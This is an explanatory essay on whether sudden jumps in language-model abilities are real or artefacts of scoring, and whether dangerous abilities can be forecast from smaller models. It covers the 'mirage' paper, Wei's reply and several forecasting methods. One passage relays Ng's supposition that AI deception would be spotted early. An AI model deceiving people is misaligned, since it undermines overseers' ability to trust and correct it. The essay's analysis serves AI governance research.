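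Steinhardt also defends thought experiments as a source of such ideas. One reader complained that all the evidence in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* was empirical and that none of it showed philosophers predicting better. Steinhardt denied claiming that they did, and suggested giving philosophy and data roughly equal weight, rather than the field's usual split of about 5 to 95. That seems to give philosophy too much weight, given its lack of a track record. Elsewhere in the series, Steinhardt argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones, which is in slight tension with the claim that trends keep breaking.

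Some precautions are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, such as being able to withdraw a model at short notice, protecting its parameters from theft and monitoring how customers use it. Anderljung and colleagues recommend all three, along with a lighter repeat of the risk assessment about every three months after release. But a company that doesn't know what the danger is will struggle to decide how much to spend on such precautions and whether they are enough to justify going ahead.

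### Opposite policies from the same premise

People who agree that dangerous abilities are hard to foresee have proposed different policies. The open letter's signatories wanted labs to stop training larger models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, arguing that they cannot find the breaking point before they reach it.

Anderljung and colleagues also believe that no rigorous method can show beforehand whether a planned model will be dangerous, but they infer that rules should be easy to change. They worry that even a list of dangerous abilities that an expert regulator could revise might be too rigid for the pace of progress. Developers would instead assess each model and respond accordingly, with options ranging from unrestricted release to deletion. They suggest that the rules initially cover models trained with more than about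 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that could fall as training became more efficient. CSET considers the ability to predict future language models "far from assured" but draws a milder conclusion, recommending more research on measurement and prediction.

A six-month halt might have been long enough to draft the shared safety protocols that the signatories wanted, but the new regulators, auditing system and liability rules they also called for would probably have taken years. A cap on size also addresses only one source of surprises. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. A lab could therefore obey the cap and still find that its model had gained an ability nobody expected. The same shift weakens any threshold based on training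 computation, including the one that Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

Flexible rules have a different weakness, because regulators can respond only to what tests reveal. To limit the harm from what tests miss, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers avoid large jumps in ability between models, and that standards define a large jump by how much more computing power a new model uses than the most compute-intensive model known to be safe. This works only if a modest increase in computing power brings a modest increase in ability, which is what the dispute over sudden jumps is about.

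## The argument that sudden jumps come from the choice of measure

Three Stanford University researchers make the best-known argument that abilities improve gradually. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) contend that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score a model's outputs, while the outputs themselves improve smoothly as models grow. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had led to the work of Wei and colleagues being "debunked," which is a much stronger claim than the paper itself makes.

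### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative number, so that a larger N means a lower loss. By the definition of loss, the probability that the model gives to the correct token is then

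p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

As the loss falls towards 0, p rises smoothly towards 1. The argument doesn't depend on this exact formula, which Schaeffer and colleagues use only as an illustration.

Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

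accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

A researcher could instead count mistakes using token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, this distance is about L × (1 − p) on average, so equal gains in p reduce it by equal amounts.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng gives a simple example in a 2024 letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. Ng compares exact match to a combination lock, which opens only if all ten digits are right. Here is how the two ways of scoring compare as a model improves:

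| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of digits right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

When a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it gets three more digits right on average, but its exact-match score rises only from about 0.1% to 11%. When the chance rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the model gets fewer than two more digits right on average, but its score rises to 90%.

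A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.5 chance of getting each digit right gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%, and this model has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero. A researcher would probably record that it cannot do the task. But somebody who guessed digits at random would succeed once in ten billion attempts, so the model has learned a great deal. The researcher would need about 10,000 questions to expect ten correct answers.

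Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models, which leaves wide gaps in the part of the curve where the score rises. They also admit that the formula wrongly assumes a model's mistakes are independent. If mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, the model will get more answers completely right than the formula predicts. They defend the formula by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones.

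### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement became gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, beat chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

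This is good evidence, because the models' answers were identical in both graphs and only the scoring differed. Its main weakness is that OpenAI offered just four model sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and no metric can show whether performance would have improved gradually between them.

The formula also explains only part of the best-known jump, in which GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1% in the small models to 8% and then 80% in the two largest. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting a digit right rose from below 22% in the small models to 43% and then 93% in the two largest. Scoring by exact match makes the rise look steeper, but by this rough calculation the models also improved very fast at individual digits.

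### BIG-Bench and vision models

Other companies had not released the models in which researchers had reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under every reasonable metric. To calculate a score for emergence, they divided the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one size to the next. A family that improves in ten equal steps scores 10, while one that stays almost flat for nine steps and then jumps scores far higher. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence.

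They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 definition, had compiled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The count of metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the 39 measure things like gender bias, where nobody would expect an ability to appear. The 92% figure would also be more informative if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since a very common metric will account for many jumps whatever causes them. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, which makes the absence of jumps under other metrics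 stronger evidence.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the worry that, with so many curves to look at, some will look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct option. For a question with two options, it is the square of the difference between 1 and that probability. If the probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. LaMDA's jumps disappeared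 under the Brier score.

That result answers an objection that Wei and colleagues had already raised in 2022. They warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence," but called this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer in which every token must be right. The Brier scores suggest that the metric can still be responsible. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if models start answering many of them correctly at about the same size, and the formula does not explain why they would.

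In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric to try to produce sudden jumps in vision models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they received credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly.

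In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Brando Miranda compares this to an interventional experiment, in which researchers change one variable and observe its effect. The experiment shows that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump, but it cannot show that this is what caused any particular jump in a language model.

### The limits of the claim

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some abilities may really emerge abruptly in language models. They claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because those models were private.

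The May 2023 preprint of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" said that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The conference version weakened this to "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed ones. Much of the publicity followed the preprint and repeated its stronger claim.

The published claim has held up well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes under continuous metrics. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks rises sharply once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even under a continuous metric. Checking the metric has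 become routine. The deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes it the first test of any claim of emergence, and also recommends varying the prompts and looking at easy and hard questions separately.

### Wei's reply

Wei answered the sceptics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. The main reply is that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would give little evidence of whether the model can add.

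Miranda takes the opposite view in the AIhub interview. A school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because one mistake doesn't show that the pupil can't do mathematics. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Partial credit is better for judging how much a model has learned, while exact match is often better for judging what somebody could do with it. CSET likewise considers a near miss worth little more in practice than complete failure. This favours Wei's view for dangerous abilities, because a program that almost breaks into a bank's network has not stolen any money.

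Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

Wei also argues that a smoother metric does not always remove the jump. On a task of transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink. On another BIG-Bench example, several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as exact match. Wei's favourite cases are tasks on which performance gets worse over several sizes and then suddenly improves, as happened with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. A different metric might smooth that curve, but the p^L formula seems unable to produce it, since under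 that formula accuracy never falls as p rises.

Another objection is that every curve would look smooth if researchers trained enough models of intermediate sizes. Wei grants that this may be true in theory, but argues that a forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve still can't tell where the rise will begin. This defends unpredictability while partly conceding sharpness, which seems like the right choice if the aim is to prepare for new abilities.

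### From gradual progress to control

Schaeffer and colleagues mention dangerous abilities only to explain why emergence attracts so much interest. Their conclusions are about how to design benchmarks, and they do not claim that gradual progress would let people control AI development.

That claim came in the publicity, in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). In it, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The article quotes the open letter that called for a pause, and suggests that people can perhaps set this particular worry aside.

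Ng goes further, arguing in the letter that AI systems' abilities will grow gradually and that harmful uses will therefore grow gradually too. Ng is confident that there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" as long as developers keep monitoring and red-teaming their systems (attacking them on purpose to find faults). Ng thinks people would also notice deception early, and compares it to a game of hide-and-seek in which two small children tried to mislead their parent but gave themselves away with loud whispers.

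Neither Schaeffer nor Ng sets out the whole inference, but it needs something like the following premises:

1. Abilities that seem to jump improve gradually under some other measure. (The experiments support this for some abilities.)
2. Dangerous abilities do so too. (Untested.)
3. Somebody chooses the right gradual measure and tracks it before the ability arrives. (Untested.)
4. That measure indicates when the ability will become dangerous. (Untested for models that did not yet exist.)
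5. Developers increase the power of their models in steps small enough for the gradual improvement to be visible. (Untested.)
6. The warning comes early enough for people to prepare or stop, and they act on it. (Untested.)

If all six are true, people will see dangerous abilities coming in time to control them. The experiments bear directly on only the first.

Arithmetic was an easy case for finding a gradual measure, because an answer divides into digits. CSET contrasts it with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without. Such a plan has no obvious equivalent of a digit, and it is unclear what one could measure in a small model to forecast when a larger one would be of real help. Slides from a Stanford reading group (2026) question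 more generally whether many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probabilities of individual tokens. Hacking may be easier to measure gradually, since a tester can divide an attack into stages and count how many a model completes.

Researchers may also find a suitable measure only after the jump has happened. Overall loss, by contrast, is always available. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity, another way of expressing loss, over time and suggested that the figures could help pace the development of frontier AI. But a comment in LessWrong's discussion of the Stanford paper quotes an older objection that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test. Loss roughly measures how good a model is overall, but someone still has to work out what that means for a particular danger.

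Ng's combination lock is a poor illustration of gradual harm. A thief who knows nine of the ten digits cannot open the lock, so the harm comes all at once even though the thief's knowledge grew digit by digit. The same would apply to a cyberattack with ten stages that all had to succeed. If a model's chance of completing each stage rose from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of completing the attack would rise from 11% to 60%. A tester who looked only for complete attacks might record several models in a row as harmless, while one who tracked the stages and knew how many there were would have a useful warning. Smooth progress can therefore help people prepare, but only if they measure the parts of a task and know how those parts combine.

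Researchers can also know that a smooth curve exists without knowing where it will go. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, said that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for." In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li replied that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump or when, so in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Li is right about the experiments, which explained curves that researchers had already drawn. Schaeffer took up the harder problem of prediction in a 2024 follow-up.

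Even a measure that rises smoothly with model size may rise in large steps from one model to the next, because developers do not train every size in between. A company might release a model that completes each stage of an attack with probability 0.8 and follow it with one at 0.95, with no model at 0.9 as a warning. Anderljung and colleagues recommend smaller steps, which would give testers more chances to notice a rise. But under an all-or-nothing measure, even a modest improvement in each stage can greatly increase what the model can accomplish.

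Ng's own example shows that most people can be unprepared even when progress is gradual. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. As Ng says, this surprised the public even though programs had been getting better at the board game for years. Specialists could have followed that improvement, but a government that wasn't following it would have been as surprised as the public.

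The largest omission in Ng's argument is how much time is available. There is "plenty of time" only if the lead time comfortably exceeds the response time, and Ng estimates neither. The formula for accuracy can't supply the lead time, because it relates a model's score to its size, not to the date. A rise from 11% to 60% might take three years or three months, depending on how fast developers scale up their models and how much they improve their training methods.

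## Whether abilities can be forecast from smaller models

A smooth curve helps people prepare only if they can extend it to a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this since 2023. Their best results are on tasks that small models already complete occasionally, and they have not been able to forecast nearly as far ahead for abilities that small models seem to lack.

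### Tasks made of many steps

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted much of that year's Stanford argument but did not conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many useful tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are chains of smaller tasks, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

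| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

The arithmetic is the same as for Ng's combination lock, but with more digits. It makes forecasting hard because small errors about the steps become large errors about the task. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will complete each step 97% of the time, give or take two percentage points. Even a forecast this precise implies a success rate anywhere from 19% to 72% on the whole task.

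The forecaster would also need to know how well the model recovers from mistakes. If a model with a 90% chance of success at each step of a 32-step task notices every failure and gets one more try, its chance per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the task rises from 3% to 72%, even though it is no better at any step on the first try. A tester who tracked only performance on the individual steps would miss the model's ability to notice mistakes, which is a separate ability.

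Barak's main objection is that somebody must first divide the task into steps. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to do that, "especially not before we solve the task." So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computing power could not.

The objection is strongest for tasks nobody has done, such as proving an open conjecture. It is weaker for breaking into a computer network, which people have done many times and can describe stage by stage. But an AI system might break in through different stages, which a list based on human attacks would not cover.

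### Smooth scores that are still hard to predict

Some of the Stanford researchers also studied prediction. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance on multiple-choice questions should be easy to predict, because there is no chain of steps and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability.

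For each question, they measured how closely the score rose with training computation across the models in a family, at each stage of the score's calculation. The score starts as a log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. The next stage is the correct answer's share of the combined probability of the available options. Accuracy then depends only on whether that share is the largest.

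On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between log likelihood and computing power was above 0.75 (1 would be perfect) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% once the calculation included the wrong options. The Brier score, the smooth measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study, did not restore it, and accuracy did worse still. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

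Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if a single wrong option gets 0.5, the model picks that one instead. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every option, right and wrong, for each question.

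Forecasting accuracy on multiple-choice questions from smaller models is difficult because larger models tend to give more probability to correct and incorrect options alike, presumably because they get better at recognising what sort of answer fits. Even when the correct answer had the same probability, the probability given to wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out this variation, because the effect of moving probability from one wrong option to another depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer.

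The Brier score changes smoothly as the probabilities change, but it is still hard to predict because it depends on all of them. A smoother metric can thus remove a jump from the graph without making performance easier to forecast.

The 2024 study measured correlations and did not make forecasts. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and its explanation applies specifically to multiple-choice questions. When a model writes its own program or plan, its answer isn't scored against a short list of wrong ones, so forecasting might be easier, or it might be hard for other reasons.

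Loss, by contrast, is easy to predict but hard to translate into abilities. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size or amount of training text. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in English (GSM8K) and in Chinese. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually.

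Du and colleagues still found the threshold, at a loss of 2.2, when they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The Brier score started to improve well before that point, but only because the models were getting better at guessing evenly. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, adding up the squared errors for all four, and the models never beat that score before the threshold. The early improvement therefore looks like steady progress on a graph but involves no knowledge of the subject.

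A forecaster who knows the loss threshold for an ability can use a scaling law to estimate how big a model has to be to reach it. But Du and colleagues found their thresholds by training models that crossed them. The scores of a model with a loss of 2.5 gave no sign that a change was coming at 2.2. A threshold also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it doesn't transfer to another company's models.

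### Forecasts that worked

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score is still the most impressive success, because it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI fitted the formula

−mean log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the training computation, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The left-hand side behaves like a loss. It is zero if the model always succeeds, and it falls along a power law as computing power grows.

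OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It sorted HumanEval problems into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The company called such predictions important for safety and said it planned to register them for a range of capabilities before large training runs.

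The forecast covered only problems that the small models sometimes solved. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because a pass rate very close to zero is difficult or impossible to estimate. The restriction was sensible, but it excludes the abilities that the dispute is about, those that small models appear to lack.

Forecasters may also usually be unable to extrapolate across a thousandfold difference in computing power. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test of similar forecasts that used models trained with less computing power to predict the known results of the one trained with the most. On the benchmark in question, the forecasts were useful if the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. When they had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

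*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring very low pass rates. A model attempts the same problem until one or two attempts succeed, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 20,000, where an ordinary test would have recorded zero.

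Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each problem, because scores on easy problems level off while scores on hard ones are still barely improving. On HumanEval they predicted a pass rate of 5.987%, and the actual figure was 5.990%. Their other three forecasts missed by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the actual score. They removed some confusing test questions beforehand, such as those whose answer is a film title that is a common word a model might produce by luck.

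One of their theorems partly answers Barak's point. If the pass rate for every step of a task follows the scaling law, the whole task improves no faster than the law predicts, because early progress comes from the easy steps and later progress is limited by the hardest ones. Someone extrapolating the whole-task curve from small models would, if anything, expect success too early, which is the safer mistake.

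However, the forecaster must be able to detect those early successes. In the 32-step example, a model needs to complete each step about 70% of the time to finish the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. On an ordinary test with 100 problems, it would need about 87% per step to average one success. PassUntil therefore detects progress earlier, but a model at 50% per step would still almost certainly score zero in 100,000 attempts.

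On some other tasks, performance improved faster than the law predicts, which is the more worrying way to depart from it. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Five showed this faster improvement as models grew, and the other three were so hard for the smallest models that some measurements were missing. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one which is nearly useless in small models later overtakes the one responsible for the early progress. If so, a curve fitted to the early progress describes the wrong mechanism. They admit that their test of this idea was superficial. A formula with two mechanisms fit the data better, but it also had more constants to adjust.

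PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses drown out small improvements. The method that Snell and colleagues developed does. It relies on fine-tuning, the extra training on a task that makes a jump appear in weaker models. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of a model on different numbers of examples, D, and recorded the loss E at which the ability first appeared. The results fitted

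E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants (C no longer stands for computing power). Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without any fine-tuning.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. This is less precise than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for computing power, an error of 0.1 at a loss of 2 is equivalent to misjudging computing power by a factor of nearly three.

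Snell and colleagues also found that performance on MMLU and another benchmark, CommonsenseQA, still jumped under a continuous metric, so the jumps their method predicts are not just an artefact of scoring. The method's main practical drawback is that it needs training examples of the ability. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would have to train its current models in that ability. That may be justified in a secure laboratory, but few outside evaluators could do it.

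### Proxy measures

Since 2025, several groups have looked for proxy measures that improve steadily in small models and still track performance on hard tasks. A small model's accuracy can give a misleading forecast. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, looked at a model with 1 billion parameters as it trained on more text. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, drifted downward, even though larger models training on the same text steadily improved.

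The rBridge method measures how well a small model predicts each token of solutions written by a much stronger model, rather than whether the small model can solve the problems itself. It gives more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about, so that a crucial step in the reasoning counts for more than a line break. On six reasoning benchmarks, this measure tracked the scores of models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, with a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

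Koh and colleagues worked out the relationship from the large models' own scores at some points in training, then predicted their scores at others. That is a good result, but it isn't quite a forecast of a model nobody has trained. They also applied one such relationship to a different set of training text, where they used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of one with 7 billion. The method also requires a stronger model that can already solve the problems, and a company building the most capable model in the world doesn't have one.

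In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) proposed 80 measures based on solutions that human experts could write. One example is how often a model's five most likely next tokens include the one the expert used. They tested the measures on early versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, by predicting its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power.

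Results varied a lot around the averages. The proxy measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, and loss or computing power did better on the other five. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure based on earlier results and hope that it keeps working. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems or test tasks on which a model works as an agent. These gaps matter because the dangerous abilities people worry about mostly involve hard reasoning or long sequences of actions.

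Much of this research aims to help developers choose training text cheaply, which is easier than forecasting specific abilities. Patel and colleagues compared 25 sets of text using tiny models that cost about a hundred-thousandth as much as the target model, and picked the better of two sets more than 85% of the time. But a developer can know which set will produce the better model without knowing whether either model will have a particular ability.

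In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Michael Hu and colleagues replaced formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the rest. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. It also did well on tasks that were absent from its training. The network gives a range with each prediction, and the ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. These ranges would help a developer decide how much to rely on a forecast.

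About 90% of the improvement came from scores early in the run, and little came from the more detailed information about loss. This makes the method less promising for emergent abilities, because a model's past scores are flat apart from some noise while it is still performing at chance. Also, all the tasks were classification tasks, in which a model chooses between given answers.

The forecasts reached very different distances ahead:

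| Forecast | Increase in training computation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's coding score | At least 1,000 times | Small models sometimes solve the problems |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Up to about 100 times | Pass rates from cheaper models on the same benchmark |
| Patel and colleagues | About 18 times | Earlier versions of the same model |
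| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | 5 times | The first fifth of the same training run |
| Snell and colleagues | Up to 4 times | Training examples for the task |
| Hu and colleagues | About 2.6 times | Guessing at random scores zero |

(The last figure follows from the sizes of the models, since Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to the parameters.)

The forecasts in the bottom two rows come closest to predicting an emergent ability. Snell and colleagues started from models that scored at chance, and some of the pass rates that Hu and colleagues measured were so low that an ordinary test would have shown nothing. These two forecasts also have the shortest reach. Money probably explains some of the difference, because university researchers can't train a model a thousand times more expensive than their small ones just to check a prediction. Even so, a developer that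 gives its next model ten times as much computing power as its last would need a forecast with a longer reach than either of these.

### Tasks that do not scale smoothly

Successful forecasts are weak evidence of how often forecasting would work on an arbitrary task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) individually examined the 46 tasks used in an earlier project. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

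The 61% includes several irregular patterns besides sudden breakthroughs, and some of these may result from the experiment's setup. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but another project with a wider range found one. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, although both had trained models on the same text. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options.

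This sensitivity to details makes forecasting harder, because developers change many details from one model to the next. Lourie and colleagues found that which of two training datasets looked better for a task could depend on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that changing only the random seed could turn a smooth curve into one with a sudden jump.

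Lourie and colleagues caution that all their data came from two earlier projects, which might share some unknown bias. They say that forecasts of this kind are unreliable "under current practice" and point out that neural networks were notoriously difficult to train until researchers worked out how.

Two of the same researchers have since found that current practice tunes small models too little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters while varying their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. Small models were very sensitive to these settings. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law for loss. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Bad tuning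 may therefore explain some reports that scaling laws break down in small models.

Better tuning improves forecasts of loss, but only up to a point. Scaling laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to models with up to 34 million parameters were still accurate at 268 million. For larger models, small chance variations in the data led to very different predictions.

Forecasting abilities from loss relies on the finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which holds only while the training data stays the same. This is enough for an engineer comparing two designs, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also gains the accompanying abilities with less compute, whatever they are. Somebody who has to prepare safeguards needs to know what those abilities are. Companies also often change their training data between models, so the finding may not apply to the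 next model.

### Abilities that come from reinforcement learning

Most of these forecasts are about pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Developers now follow it with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. A forecast for pretraining was then a reasonable forecast for the finished model. It is less reasonable now, because Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from training after the initial run.

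Loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to the abilities of models with a lot of this later training. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, which had received different kinds of further training, by their loss on web text. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks, while a combination of the proxy measures reached 0.81. The later training is not the only possible cause of the weak correlation, because the models also differed in their pretraining data, which would itself weaken the link between loss and results.

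Reinforcement learning could create thresholds of its own, because an algorithm can only reward successes that the model produces. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem during training. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, it will solve about one problem in 1,600 and have almost nothing to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100, it will solve nearly half the problems at least once. A moderate improvement in pretraining might therefore determine whether reinforcement learning achieves nothing or works very well, even though both models would have scored close to zero on an ordinary test before it.

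This is an inference from how the method works, and developers can make the threshold less sharp by starting with easier problems or rewarding partial progress. It still suggests that the success rate is worth measuring before reinforcement learning begins, when repeated sampling of the kind Hu and colleagues used could detect a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

The shift that Snell and colleagues found with fine-tuning is another reason to think that a forecast based on pretraining alone is likely to be too late for a company that trains for an ability directly. They trained on worked examples, and reinforcement learning could produce a shift of quite a different size.

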